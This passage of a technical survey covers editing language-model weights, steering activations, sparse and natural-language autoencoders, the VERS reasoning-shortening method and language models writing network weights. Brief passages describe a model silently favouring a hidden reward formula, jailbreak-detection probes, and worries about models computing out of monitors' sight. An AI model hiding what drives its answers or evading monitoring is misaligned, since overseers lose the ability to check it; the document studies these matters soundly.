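The scores cover only edits that had worked and follow-up questions that relied on facts the model already knew. Even so, methods that edit the weights averaged only 38% to 66%. Models nearly always handled other names for the same subject correctly. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5% for logical generalisation and about 38% for each of the two tests that combine facts. The problem persists with newer methods, as *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalisation the most challenging category.

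ROME's design explains much of this. It computes the key at the last token of the subject's name, and in these models each token can draw only on earlier ones. "Prince's mother is" and "Prince's brother is" therefore produce the same key, so the model uses one edited value for every question about Prince. ROME scored 37.6% on the other-relations test, so an edit about a sibling often replaced a correct answer about something else with a wrong one. Carminowe has a different key, and the edit wasn't designed to change the value stored there, so a question about Carminowe's siblings retrieves a value that still lacks Prince. For the same reason, "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits.

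Cohen and colleagues also tried leaving the weights unchanged and stating the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". This method scored 29 points higher than ROME on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model. The network could evidently work out many of the consequences of a fact stated in the prompt, so a lack of reasoning ability can't fully explain ROME's failures. But the prompt has to include the fact every time, and a developer with thousands of corrections must decide which ones to include for each question.

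Of 200 follow-up questions that LLaMA failed after editing with ROME, the model gave its old answer to only 20.5%. It avoided answering 45%, for example with "unknown", and gave a wrong object or unrelated text for the rest. For a person relying on the model, these responses are arguably worse than an outdated answer, which is at least consistent with related facts.

### Long runs of edits

A developer who maintains a model will receive corrections over months, and each edit starts from weights that earlier edits have changed. The 2×2 memory shows what can go wrong. Suppose somebody notices the damage to (0.8, 0.6) and uses the same formula to give that key its old value back. The new matrix is

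W″ = [[0.64, 0.48], [0.36, 0.52]]

The repaired key returns the right value again. But (1, 0) now returns (0.64, 0.36), so the repair has undone most of the first edit. It has also changed the value of (0, 1), which the first edit had not affected, to (0.48, 0.52).

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports the same pattern in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. As edits accumulated, the model forgot earlier ones and steadily lost neighbouring facts. It forgot almost three times as many edits with ROME as with MEMIT, though MEMIT was less reliable at writing each new one. In Yang and colleagues' realistic test, models edited with either method answered fewer than 1% of the edited questions correctly after 1,000 edits made one at a time. Fine-tuned models answered between 23% and 53% correctly, depending on the model, but fine-tuning badly damaged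 their answers to unrelated questions.

Liu and colleagues found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed within 2,000 single edits to a Llama 3 model, while solving for all the edits together still worked at 10,000. Solving for everything again whenever a correction arrives would mean storing every pair. They showed that this is unnecessary. Their update gives exactly the same matrix as the joint solution, and simplifies to

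W_new = W_now + λ₁(v − W_now k) kᵀ A⁻¹

A is a running total that starts as λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ and gains λ₁kkᵀ with each edit, including the current one. It protects earlier edits along with the original facts. The term v − W_now k accounts for how earlier edits have already affected the new key. As Liu and colleagues formulate them, the older methods don't account for this, so unwanted changes accumulate. In the worst case, the size of the weights grows linearly with the number of edits if a method ignores earlier edits, and logarithmically if it only protects their keys. With the new update, the size stays below a fixed limit.

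This is one of the strongest results of 2026 for long runs of edits. The table shows how Alibaba's Qwen3-8B performed as single edits accumulated. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Score | CounterFact, 1,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 edits | zsRE, 1,000 edits | zsRE, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompts | 98.8% | 91.3% | 94.8% | 90.9% |
| Paraphrases | 54.4% | 49.0% | 89.1% | 84.5% |
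| Locality | 11.3% | 8.8% | 38.2% | 37.2% |
| MMLU | 72.5% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 70.5% |

The model still worked, which is a real advance on collapse after 2,000 edits. But half of the paraphrases failed on CounterFact, whose statements are false and therefore harder to write in. The locality scores may overstate the damage to unrelated answers. Taken literally, they mean that the model changed most of those answers, but low scores can also reflect questions that the model never answered well. Even unedited GPT-2 XL scored only 24.2% for locality on zsRE, a set of factual questions, in Meng and colleagues' experiments. Locality also fell only slightly between 1,000 and 10,000 edits. The proof of exact equivalence covers a single edited layer, or several layers edited independently, but not methods in which a change to one layer alters the keys of the next.

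In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) argue that existing methods overfit to the exact prompt used for the edit, which is consistent with the weak scores on paraphrases. They add training on preferences among the model's own ways of answering, and replay old edits so that the model keeps them. They report much better generalisation with no loss of general ability.

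### Finding a fact and choosing where to edit

ROME appeared to be a success for interpretability, because researchers had found where a network stores its facts and changed those facts by editing that place. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether finding where facts are stored had helped with editing them.

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit by averaging causal traces over many facts. But when Hase and colleagues traced 652 individual facts in GPT-J, many seemed to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit. If tracing is a good guide, an edit should work best in the layer where the fact's trace is strongest. Hase and colleagues tested this by editing each fact at several layers and comparing the results with its trace.

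The strength of a fact's trace was almost unrelated to the success of the edit. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the trace raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, stronger traces went with slightly less successful edits.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little when Hase and colleagues used scores based on paraphrases and similar subjects, another model or other editing methods. They then changed the task to resemble tracing more closely, for example by erasing a known fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation. Their experiments covered short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights, so larger models or other kinds of knowledge could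 behave differently.

Their explanation is that many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what another contributes. A bookkeeper can similarly correct an account's total by adding an adjustment while the wrong entry stays in place. An edit can therefore leave the original fact in the weights, which matters little for correcting an answer about Messi's team but a great deal for removing hazardous knowledge.

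In ordinary software, finding the faulty line usually tells a programmer where to make the repair. Hase and colleagues' result means that developers can't assume this of a network and have to test a proposed location by editing there. If edits work in many places, a successful edit is also poor evidence that somebody has found where the network stores the fact. Causal tracing still helped by drawing attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

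### Which other beliefs should change

Even a perfect editing method would need a standard for what counts as a correct result. The general problem, which philosophers call belief revision, is how someone who learns something new should change their other beliefs. According to a classic theory from 1985, they should give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value, but no theory is generally accepted. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that model editing inherits this problem, and they list twelve open questions.

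Some edits fit several possible worlds. An edit that makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots could mean that both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from somewhere else. Other edits have too many consequences to list. If the Moon were made of cheese, a model might also need new facts about whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and whether somebody lied about it. Even for ordinary facts, the right amount of change can be unknown. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should affect the probability a model assigns to that species being venomous, but experts may disagree about how much.

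Benchmarks have to specify which other facts should change when one fact is edited. Cohen and colleagues, for instance, say that moving Rome from Italy to France would change the language spoken there. But a city can change country without changing its language, so it would also be reasonable for the edited model to answer that people in Rome speak Italian.

The difficulty is smaller when the edit corrects a real mistake, because the right consequences are then the true ones, and people can look many of them up. Most tests instead replace true facts with false ones, so the right consequences are those of a world nobody has described. Hase and colleagues point out that earlier work found inserting falsehoods easier than correcting mistakes, so these tests may also overstate how well editing repairs errors.

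They generated 204 million tokens of simple statements from Wikidata, a public database of facts, with known links between properties, such as where people studied and what they do for a living. They then trained a model with 83 million weights on this text. To get a clear standard for comparison, they used a separate statistical model that applied Bayes' rule to calculate how strongly the same text, plus each edit, supported every related statement.

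They edited the network with a rank-one form of LoRA, which other researchers had found competitive with ROME. The edited network always gave the new answer to the edited statement, but when the edit should also have changed its answer about a linked property, it gave the right answer only 1% of the time. For example, after one edit changed a person's education to San Salvador University, their most likely occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the network did not give the new answer. It also did not accept a sentence stating that the edited claim was true. Larger models may do better, since this one handled logic very poorly even before the edit.

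It is also unclear whose belief an edit changes. A language model learns from many authors who disagree, and may reproduce different views in different contexts. An edit tied to one prompt could change one of these views and leave the others unchanged. The different answers Anthropic's models gave about "Claude" and "you" suggest this is a practical concern.

A developer who knows which consequences of a new fact are right can write them into training documents. *Believe It or Not* (2025) compares AlphaEdit with fine-tuning on synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that describe a world in which the new fact is true. These documents can convey facts with too many parts for a one-sentence edit, but somebody still has to decide what the documents should include about that world. Without extra precautions, the fine-tuned model also brought up the new fact in answer to unrelated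 questions.

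## Changing a model's activations as it runs

A developer can change a model's activations as well as the data and the weights. Activations are roughly like the intermediate representation that many compilers produce, a form between source code and machine code that other tools can inspect and rewrite before the compiler finishes. A model's early layers compute activations from the input, and its later layers compute the output from them. Reading an activation means using its numbers to infer something about the text or about what the model will do next. Writing one means changing its numbers and letting the remaining layers continue from there.

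### A steering vector from two sets of texts

The simplest way to write an activation is to add a steering vector. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) uses a version from 2024 by Rimsky and colleagues, which averages over many examples:

1. Collect pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as a flattering and a plain reply to the same question.
2. Run the model on all of them and save the residual stream at one layer.
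3. Average the activations for each set and subtract: v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻).
4. When the model answers a new prompt, add a multiple of the result at the same layer: h′ = h + a·v.

Replies become more flattering when *a* is positive and less flattering when it is negative. The persona vectors that Chen, Arditi and colleagues used during fine-tuning are steering vectors of this kind.

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers per token, and four replies produced these activations:

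| Reply | Activation |
|---|---|
| Plain, informal | (1, 1) |
| Plain, formal | (3, 3) |
| Flattering, informal | (3, 1) |
| Flattering, formal | (5, 3) |

The flattering replies average (4, 2) and the plain ones (2, 2), so the difference, v, is (2, 0). With a = −1, the activation (5, 3) becomes (3, 3), which belongs to a plain, formal reply. The later layers then continue as if the reply had been plain from the start.

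If the examples had been badly chosen, with every flattering one formal and every plain one informal, v would have been (4, 2). Subtracting it from (5, 3) would have given (1, 1), removing the formality along with the flattery. Even a good vector acts on every reply, including those without the fault. Subtracting (2, 0) from the plain, formal reply gives (1, 3), which is unlike any of the four.

The developer also has to choose a layer. Raj searched every layer of four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, for seven behaviours including sycophancy and refusal. The best layers were 11 to 13 of 32 in Llama 2, but 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5, so the best layer in one model is a poor predictor of the best layer in another.

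### Finding features without naming them first

To make a steering vector, somebody has to name the behaviour and collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that finds thousands of directions at once in unlabelled activations. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, define it as an encoder followed by a decoder:

z = σ(h·W_enc + b_enc)

ĥ = z·W_dec + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list, z, with one entry for each feature, and σ sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining entry by that feature's direction, which is a row of W_dec, and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

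‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (number of non-zero entries in z)

The first term favours accurate rebuilding, the second favours using few features at a time, and λ sets the balance. Researchers hope that a feature active in only a few texts will correspond to something a person can name. A person or a language model then labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

To turn a feature up or down, the developer sets its entry in z to a chosen value c, runs the decoder, and adds back whatever part of h the SAE had failed to rebuild. The other features cancel out, which leaves

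h′ = h + (c − z_f) · d_f

Here z_f is the feature's current value and d_f is its direction. This is a steering vector whose strength depends on how active the feature already is. In the two-number example, an SAE might learn the direction (1, 0) for flattery and (1, 1) for formality. The flattering, formal reply is 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1). The fixed vector would shift every reply by the same amount, but setting flattery to zero changes this reply to (3, 3) and leaves the plain, formal reply unchanged, because its flattery is already zero.

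The example also shows that detecting a feature and adding it can require different directions. The first number rises with both flattery and formality, so a flattery detector has to subtract the second number from the first, using the direction (1, −1). Steering along that direction could turn (5, 3) into (4, 4). The detector would no longer find any flattery, but the reply would have become more formal. For this reason, Jørgensen and Hansen take the decoder's directions, not the encoder's, as the features.

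Early results with SAEs were encouraging. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* reported that a single SAE feature for anger steered GPT-2 XL better than an existing anger vector, although similar work on a wedding vector had mixed results.

### Reading, causing and correcting

Reports about features often run together three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
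|---|---|
| People can read the feature | Its value predicts some property of new texts |
| The feature causes the behaviour | Changing it changes the behaviour, and a random change of the same size does not |
| Changing it is a good correction | The behaviour improves in real use, other abilities survive, and no simpler method does better |

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested reading and steering separately for 500 concepts, on versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion weights. To test reading, they measured how reliably each method gave higher scores to texts that contained a concept than to texts that did not. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To test steering, they had the model follow ordinary instructions while the method tried to work the concept into the answer. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following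 the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A method therefore scores zero if it makes the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignore the question.

| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering towards it |
|---|---|---|
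| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled activations, was among the best methods for detecting concepts and nearly the worst for steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the SAE feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. Good detection is therefore weak evidence that a direction will control the model's behaviour. Hase and colleagues had found something similar in the weights, where the strength of a fact's causal trace barely predicted where an edit would work.

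For correction, prompting beat every other method on average, and its lead was largest on the bigger model. A prompt also changes the activations, but through the network's ordinary processing of text, which it was trained to do. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison a little unfair, because the model's developers had trained it to follow instructions. Their objection is fair when judging SAEs, but a developer correcting a fault can still use that training. AxBench tests only whether a method can insert a concept, whereas most corrections remove something. A prompt that tells a model not to flatter may work less well than one that tells it to mention a bridge.

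SAEs probably deserved a better score than they got. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the feature labels came from an automatic process that favours individual words over abstract ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features with user tags from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept up to 50 of the best matches from each site. Steering with these features scored nearly as well as LoRA but still below prompting. The selection limits what this means in practice, because they began with features that work and asked what each one stands for, whereas a developer begins with a fault for which the SAE may have no good feature.

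In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published a negative result on using SAEs to read activations. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, including ones hidden by jailbreaks (wordings that get round a model's refusals), and tested them on jailbreaks absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on these. A probe limited to one SAE feature failed to fit its own training data, and one that used about 20 features fitted it but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chats closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when given only the SAE's rebuilt activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost some of the information about harmful intent.

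The team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority but kept them as a tool. SAEs had been useful for finding flaws in the data, such as formatting that differed between the harmful and harmless prompts, which a probe could have exploited. Even this advantage may be small, since *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from simple methods without SAEs.

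The researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment did not measure how well SAEs separate concepts. Even a perfect SAE, with every concept in its own feature, might not produce a better detector, because a classifier limited to a few concepts will not necessarily generalise better. Neel Nanda, one of the team, replied that the decision also rested on failures in several other practical uses, the many known defects of SAEs, and successes that seemed niche. Both accepted that SAEs help people form hypotheses about a model, but Nanda was unsure whether that justified making them the centre of the field.

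### Turning activations into text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in sentences, whereas an SAE can describe it only as a sum of features from a fixed list. Anthropic published the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). An NLA consists of two language models trained as a pair, both starting as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor is trained to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone.

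The pair trains in two stages:

1. Fine-tune both models on summaries of texts, paired with the activation at the end of each text. Without this stage, the verbaliser writes nonsense.
2. Have the verbaliser write several explanations of each activation. Use RL to make the explanations with the smallest reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖², more likely, and at the same time train the reconstructor to lower that error.

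Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert this error to a score, where always guessing the average activation gets 0 and perfect rebuilding gets 1. The first stage reaches 0.3 to 0.4 and the second reaches 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights, the second stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or about $1,150 at the $2 per chip-hour that *Olmo 3* assumes. Running an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation it explains.

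Because the reconstructor turns text into an activation, a person can edit an activation by editing its explanation. The developer rebuilds both the original explanation and the edited one, takes the difference Δ, and adds it to the real activation:

h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

With α = 1, the added vector is as long as the activation. Using the difference between the two reconstructions largely cancels the errors common to both.

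Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the explanation already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. They edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and steered only at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

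The edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment rules out that explanation, at least for a different behaviour. A user asked for a random odd number, but the standing instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of a single token made odd answers more common than a random vector did. This edit did not specify which kind of number to give, so it probably changed something earlier in the computation. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the set-up through Anthropic's public service.

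Reading explanations of a model's activations has helped to find a fault in training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, and the explanations referred to Russian even before that word. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. The team suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language, and later found some. The activations helped to diagnose the fault, but the natural way to repair it was to change the training data.

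### False statements in the explanations

NLA explanations often contain false statements. One explanation, for a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring tokens. They advise reading explanations for themes and checking any hypothesis by other means.

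Anthropic's researchers found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training went on. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues found that unsupported details increased under the standard training, even as the explanations became more useful for predicting behaviour. They studied NLAs for three families of open models, whereas Anthropic studied its own, so the trend may depend on the model or on how the researchers counted false claims. Lek and colleagues propose rewarding explanations for distinguishing between whole distributions of activations, and report that this curbs the increase in unsupported details.

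*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a more direct remedy. Near the end of training, a language model compared each explanation with the text, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate. Applying the same reward throughout training made the explanations vague and full of hedges, presumably because vague claims are seldom false.

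A judge can check an explanation's claims about the text by comparing them with the text. Claims about what the model intends or why it acts are much harder to check, and these matter most for correction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that nothing in the objective forces explanations to be faithful, yet people often judge an explanation by how well the activation can be reconstructed from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that good reconstruction shows only that the explanation identifies the activation. For example, if an explanation says that the text is cautious and adds a reason for the caution, the reconstructor may need only the first part, so the reason could be wrong without making the reconstruction worse.

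Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the historical period of a book extract, or the age or native language of a writer. The model was nearly always more accurate when given NLA explanations of its own activations than when given the text, so the explanations contained information that the model held but didn't report well. They also asked whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which is a question about what the model would have done without the hint. Improving the NLAs did not improve results on this test. They cite a related finding by Karvonen and colleagues that NLAs and several other tools were no better than reading the transcript for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

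### VERS: editing doubt out of a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and often check work that was already right. In November 2026, *VERS* ("Verbalize, Edit, Reconstruct, Steer"; Vitenko, 2026) tested whether edited explanations could remove this unneeded checking.

Vitenko trained an NLA on Qwen3-1.7B and took one of the model's solutions to a competition problem, in which 35 paragraphs began with a word signalling doubt, such as "Wait" or "But". Just before each of these paragraphs, the verbaliser generated an explanation of the activation, with a prediction of the upcoming text in its last paragraph. One prediction was a question about a possible miscalculation. Vitenko replaced each prediction with a fixed paragraph saying that the solution would continue with "Therefore". Vitenko then converted the original and edited explanations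 back into activations and averaged the 35 differences to get a single direction. The finished system adds this direction at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens, without using the NLA.

Single edits had roughly the effect their wording suggests, and the results are good evidence that this effect is causal. Without an edit, at points just before a paragraph beginning with "Wait", the model went on to express doubt 96.5% of the time. An edit predicting that the solution would continue lowered this to 74.2%, while a random vector of the same length lowered it only to 94.1%. Before ordinary paragraphs, an edit predicting doubt raised the rate from 8.8% to 35.1%.

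The table compares the averaged direction with an instruction to solve the problem concisely without repeating calculations. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH-500 contains harder, competition-style problems.

| Test | Tokens saved, VERS | Change in accuracy, VERS | Tokens saved, prompt | Change in accuracy, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, all 1,319 questions | 45.8% | −0.8 points | 34.9% | −0.1 points |
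| GSM8K, 322 questions including the harder ones | 51.0% | −0.2 points | 32.1% | +2.6 points |
| MATH-500 | 31.3% | −3.1 points | 23.9% | −1.8 points |

VERS always saved more tokens than the prompt but was always less accurate. The two were close on 997 GSM8K questions that the model reliably solved. VERS also saved more tokens than a direction found the ordinary way, by subtracting averages, so editing explanations was at least a competitive way to find a direction. The same direction shortened the reasoning of Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion weights when it was transferred with a linear map and given a new strength for each model. But on hard competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points at every model size.

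These losses are consistent with VERS removing checks the model needed. Even in the solution that supplied the direction, one of the doubts was useful, because the model had calculated an area of 624 where the problem gave 288. But in 1,000 other solutions, only 1.8% of episodes of doubt turned a wrong answer into a right one, while 41% left a right answer unchanged.

Vitenko then tried to preserve accuracy by turning the steering off when a useful check was about to begin. A probe could predict these moments fairly well from the activations, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The steering also had a real effect, but combining it with the probe did not give a better correction. Turning the steering off at the predicted moments preserved no more accuracy than turning it off equally often at random, and it saved fewer tokens.

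Although an edited explanation is easy to read, its wording was also an unreliable guide to the edit's effect over a whole solution. Vitenko built a second direction from the same 35 places by replacing the prediction with "Wait, let me double-check that." This direction did not measurably increase doubt, possibly because the model was already about to express doubt in those places and the edit changed little. Reversing the original direction at low strength, however, nearly doubled the number of doubtful paragraphs. Five paraphrases of the "Therefore" edit also produced noticeably different directions.

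It is also unclear how much the explanations contribute. Vitenko did not test whether two hand-written sentences, one about checking and one about continuing, would produce an equally good direction without the verbaliser. The NLA also rebuilt activations much less accurately for reasoning (0.30) than for web pages and chats (0.63 overall).

### What steering costs

Steering is easy to undo, but the developer must apply it every time the model runs, and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. Each added vector also moves the activation away from what the network would have computed, and a large enough change makes answers worse. In AxBench, the model followed instructions less well as steering got stronger, with every steering method.

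Raj's study, also from November 2026, measured how much behaviour can change before this damage exceeds a limit. Raj considered only steering strengths that kept the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy above −1, −3 or −5 points on three tests of knowledge, science and common sense. For each of the four models and seven behaviours, and for steering in each direction, Raj chose the strength within the limit that had the largest effect on behaviour, then tested it unchanged on new questions.

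| Permitted loss | Settings with any steering, of 56 | Still effective and within the limit on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

On multiple-choice questions that were not used to choose the settings, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 points on average, almost exactly as much as on the data used to choose them. Random vectors had almost no effect. Most failures were due to lost ability. At the strictest limit, which allowed a loss of 1 point, the best choice for 32 of the 56 combinations was not to steer. Some failures at this limit may reflect statistical uncertainty, since a confidence interval can cross it even when the model has lost no ability.

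The limit protects only the abilities that the developer measures. Accuracy on GSM8K, which was not one of the three protected tests, fell by about 10 points on average with the 3-point settings. That test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically significant in 14 of the 56 cases. Steering one behaviour could also change another, and the angle between their directions only weakly predicted how much.

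Changes in multiple-choice answers did not always carry over to free text. Raj had a language model rate written answers from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed each behaviour:

| Behaviour | Steered against it | No steering | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering against sycophancy worked as intended. Steering against hallucination slightly increased it in the written answers, although the same vectors had usually moved the model in the right direction on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The written test used only 24 prompts for each behaviour, so the increase may be noise, but the test provides no evidence that the correction worked.

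## Weight edits worked out by language models

Karpathy found it "kind of hard" to write code directly in weights, but it might be easier for a language model. In early November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell what a network does from its weights, repair a faulty network and write new ones from scratch, without gradient descent. Takehi suggested that models may come to treat weights "like readable, editable code" (Franzen, 2026, *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*). If a language model could find and repair faults directly in the weights, people might come to prefer editing them, and the weights would then meet the GPL's definition of source code, the preferred form of a work for making modifications to it.

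Takehi and colleagues at MIT ran eight experiments that differed a lot in what Astra could see and do. In three, on networks with 17,000 to 172,000 weights, Astra read the weights as text and had no tools. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that every experiment on a real language model let Astra write Python programs, and that the most publicised one also let it run the model on practice problems. Honnibal considers it misleading to present such different techniques as one ability.

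### Reading weights

In the first experiment, Astra received the 17,253 weights of a network that had learned to play a video game on a small grid, and had to name the game. It named the correct game for all four networks it was given. It also named the shapes that three small image generators had learned to draw.

These networks were unusually easy to read. Their inputs had labels such as "agent" and "moving objects" for each square of the grid, so a reader who finds the agent's weights along the bottom row can guess that the agent is a paddle and the game is Breakout. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) turned the first layer of each network into a heat map with three lines of Python, and thinks a person could name at least three of the games from the pictures. The task also doesn't need a frontier model. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop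 can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) gave an open-weight model the same prompts, and it named Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout after 46 to 65 minutes on each.

A language model's internal activations have no such labels, which makes the weights between them much harder to interpret, as Olah pointed out. Astra still had one clear success with language models. It used Python to examine three small transformers that predict text one character at a time, and correctly identified every attention head (one of several units in a layer's attention) that copies earlier text. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) rates this as stronger evidence than the naming tests because the team could check the answer against measurements. Maier adds that Astra used a method Elhage and colleagues had already published for finding such heads.

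In the experiment closest to diagnosing a real fault, Astra had to pick out a sycophantic version of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google. It failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights. The team then let it see attention patterns, which show how much each token draws on the others, for texts that Astra chose. With these it picked the sycophantic model in three pairs out of three, which Maier notes would happen by chance one time in eight.

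A model computes attention patterns afresh for each text, so they are activations. Other evidence suggests that activations are the better place to look for this kind of fault. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in a model's activations, and that simple tools can identify the subject from them.

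Even if an AI could read a network's weights perfectly, a developer who couldn't read them would have to rely on the AI's explanation and then test the result. Eam and Skye (2026) have a related worry, that a model can do a lot of work inside its own activations, where people can't easily monitor it. In *What Did Astra See?*, they gave Astra the raw pixel values of a playing card as a list of numbers, without the image's dimensions, and Astra correctly guessed that it was the jack of spades.

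### Repairing and writing small networks

One repair resembled ordinary debugging. A network controlled a simulated car that had to back up before jumping over an obstacle, and the car failed in all 256 trial runs. Astra received the weights and a recording of one failure. In a single reply, without tools, it changed 3.5% of the weights, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. Maier considers the measurement solid but notes that it covers one task and one edit.

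Astra also wrote networks for three simple video games, starting from all-zero weights. Its Breakout network scored 517.4 points, compared with 25.3 for a network that the team had trained for 500 million steps by reinforcement learning. Its Asterix network nearly matched the trained one, with 53.2 points to 55.2, and its Seaquest network did clearly worse, with 53.1 to 88.9. Astra also wrote a network with 1.5 million weights for Go on a 9×9 board. When Astra could run and revise this network up to 50 times, it won 70% to 79% of its games against a trained network of the same size. When Astra had no chance to run and revise it, the network won 26% to 43%.

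Astra wrote the Breakout network by working out a short program that calculates where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, then translating that program into weights. Maier calls this a real ability but says it isn't evidence that Astra understands the weights that training produces. Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, had Claude Fable 5.2 write all 5,994 weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits, and found that the result resembled the hand-crafted methods people used before deep learning. Kim, in *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, used the same general approach for part of a language model. In all these cases, the program is the source and the weights are still the compiled output, so somebody who wanted to change the network's behaviour would change the program and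 translate it again.

### Stopping a small model's loops

The best-known experiment used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba. It tends to repeat the same few lines until it runs out of tokens, and its documentation warns about this. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make the model better at mathematics without using gradients. The prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem but gave no remedy. Astra could write Python and run the model 50 times, each time on a batch of problems or texts.

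Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed what Astra did from the published logs:

1. It wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a version that loops.
2. It ran the model on all eight and used the difference in average activations, scaled to length 1, as a steering vector for looping, u.
3. In layers 15 and 19, it took the second matrix of the MLP and changed its columns, w_j, to w_j − α(uᵀw_j)u.
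4. It tried different values of α and different choices of columns on practice problems.

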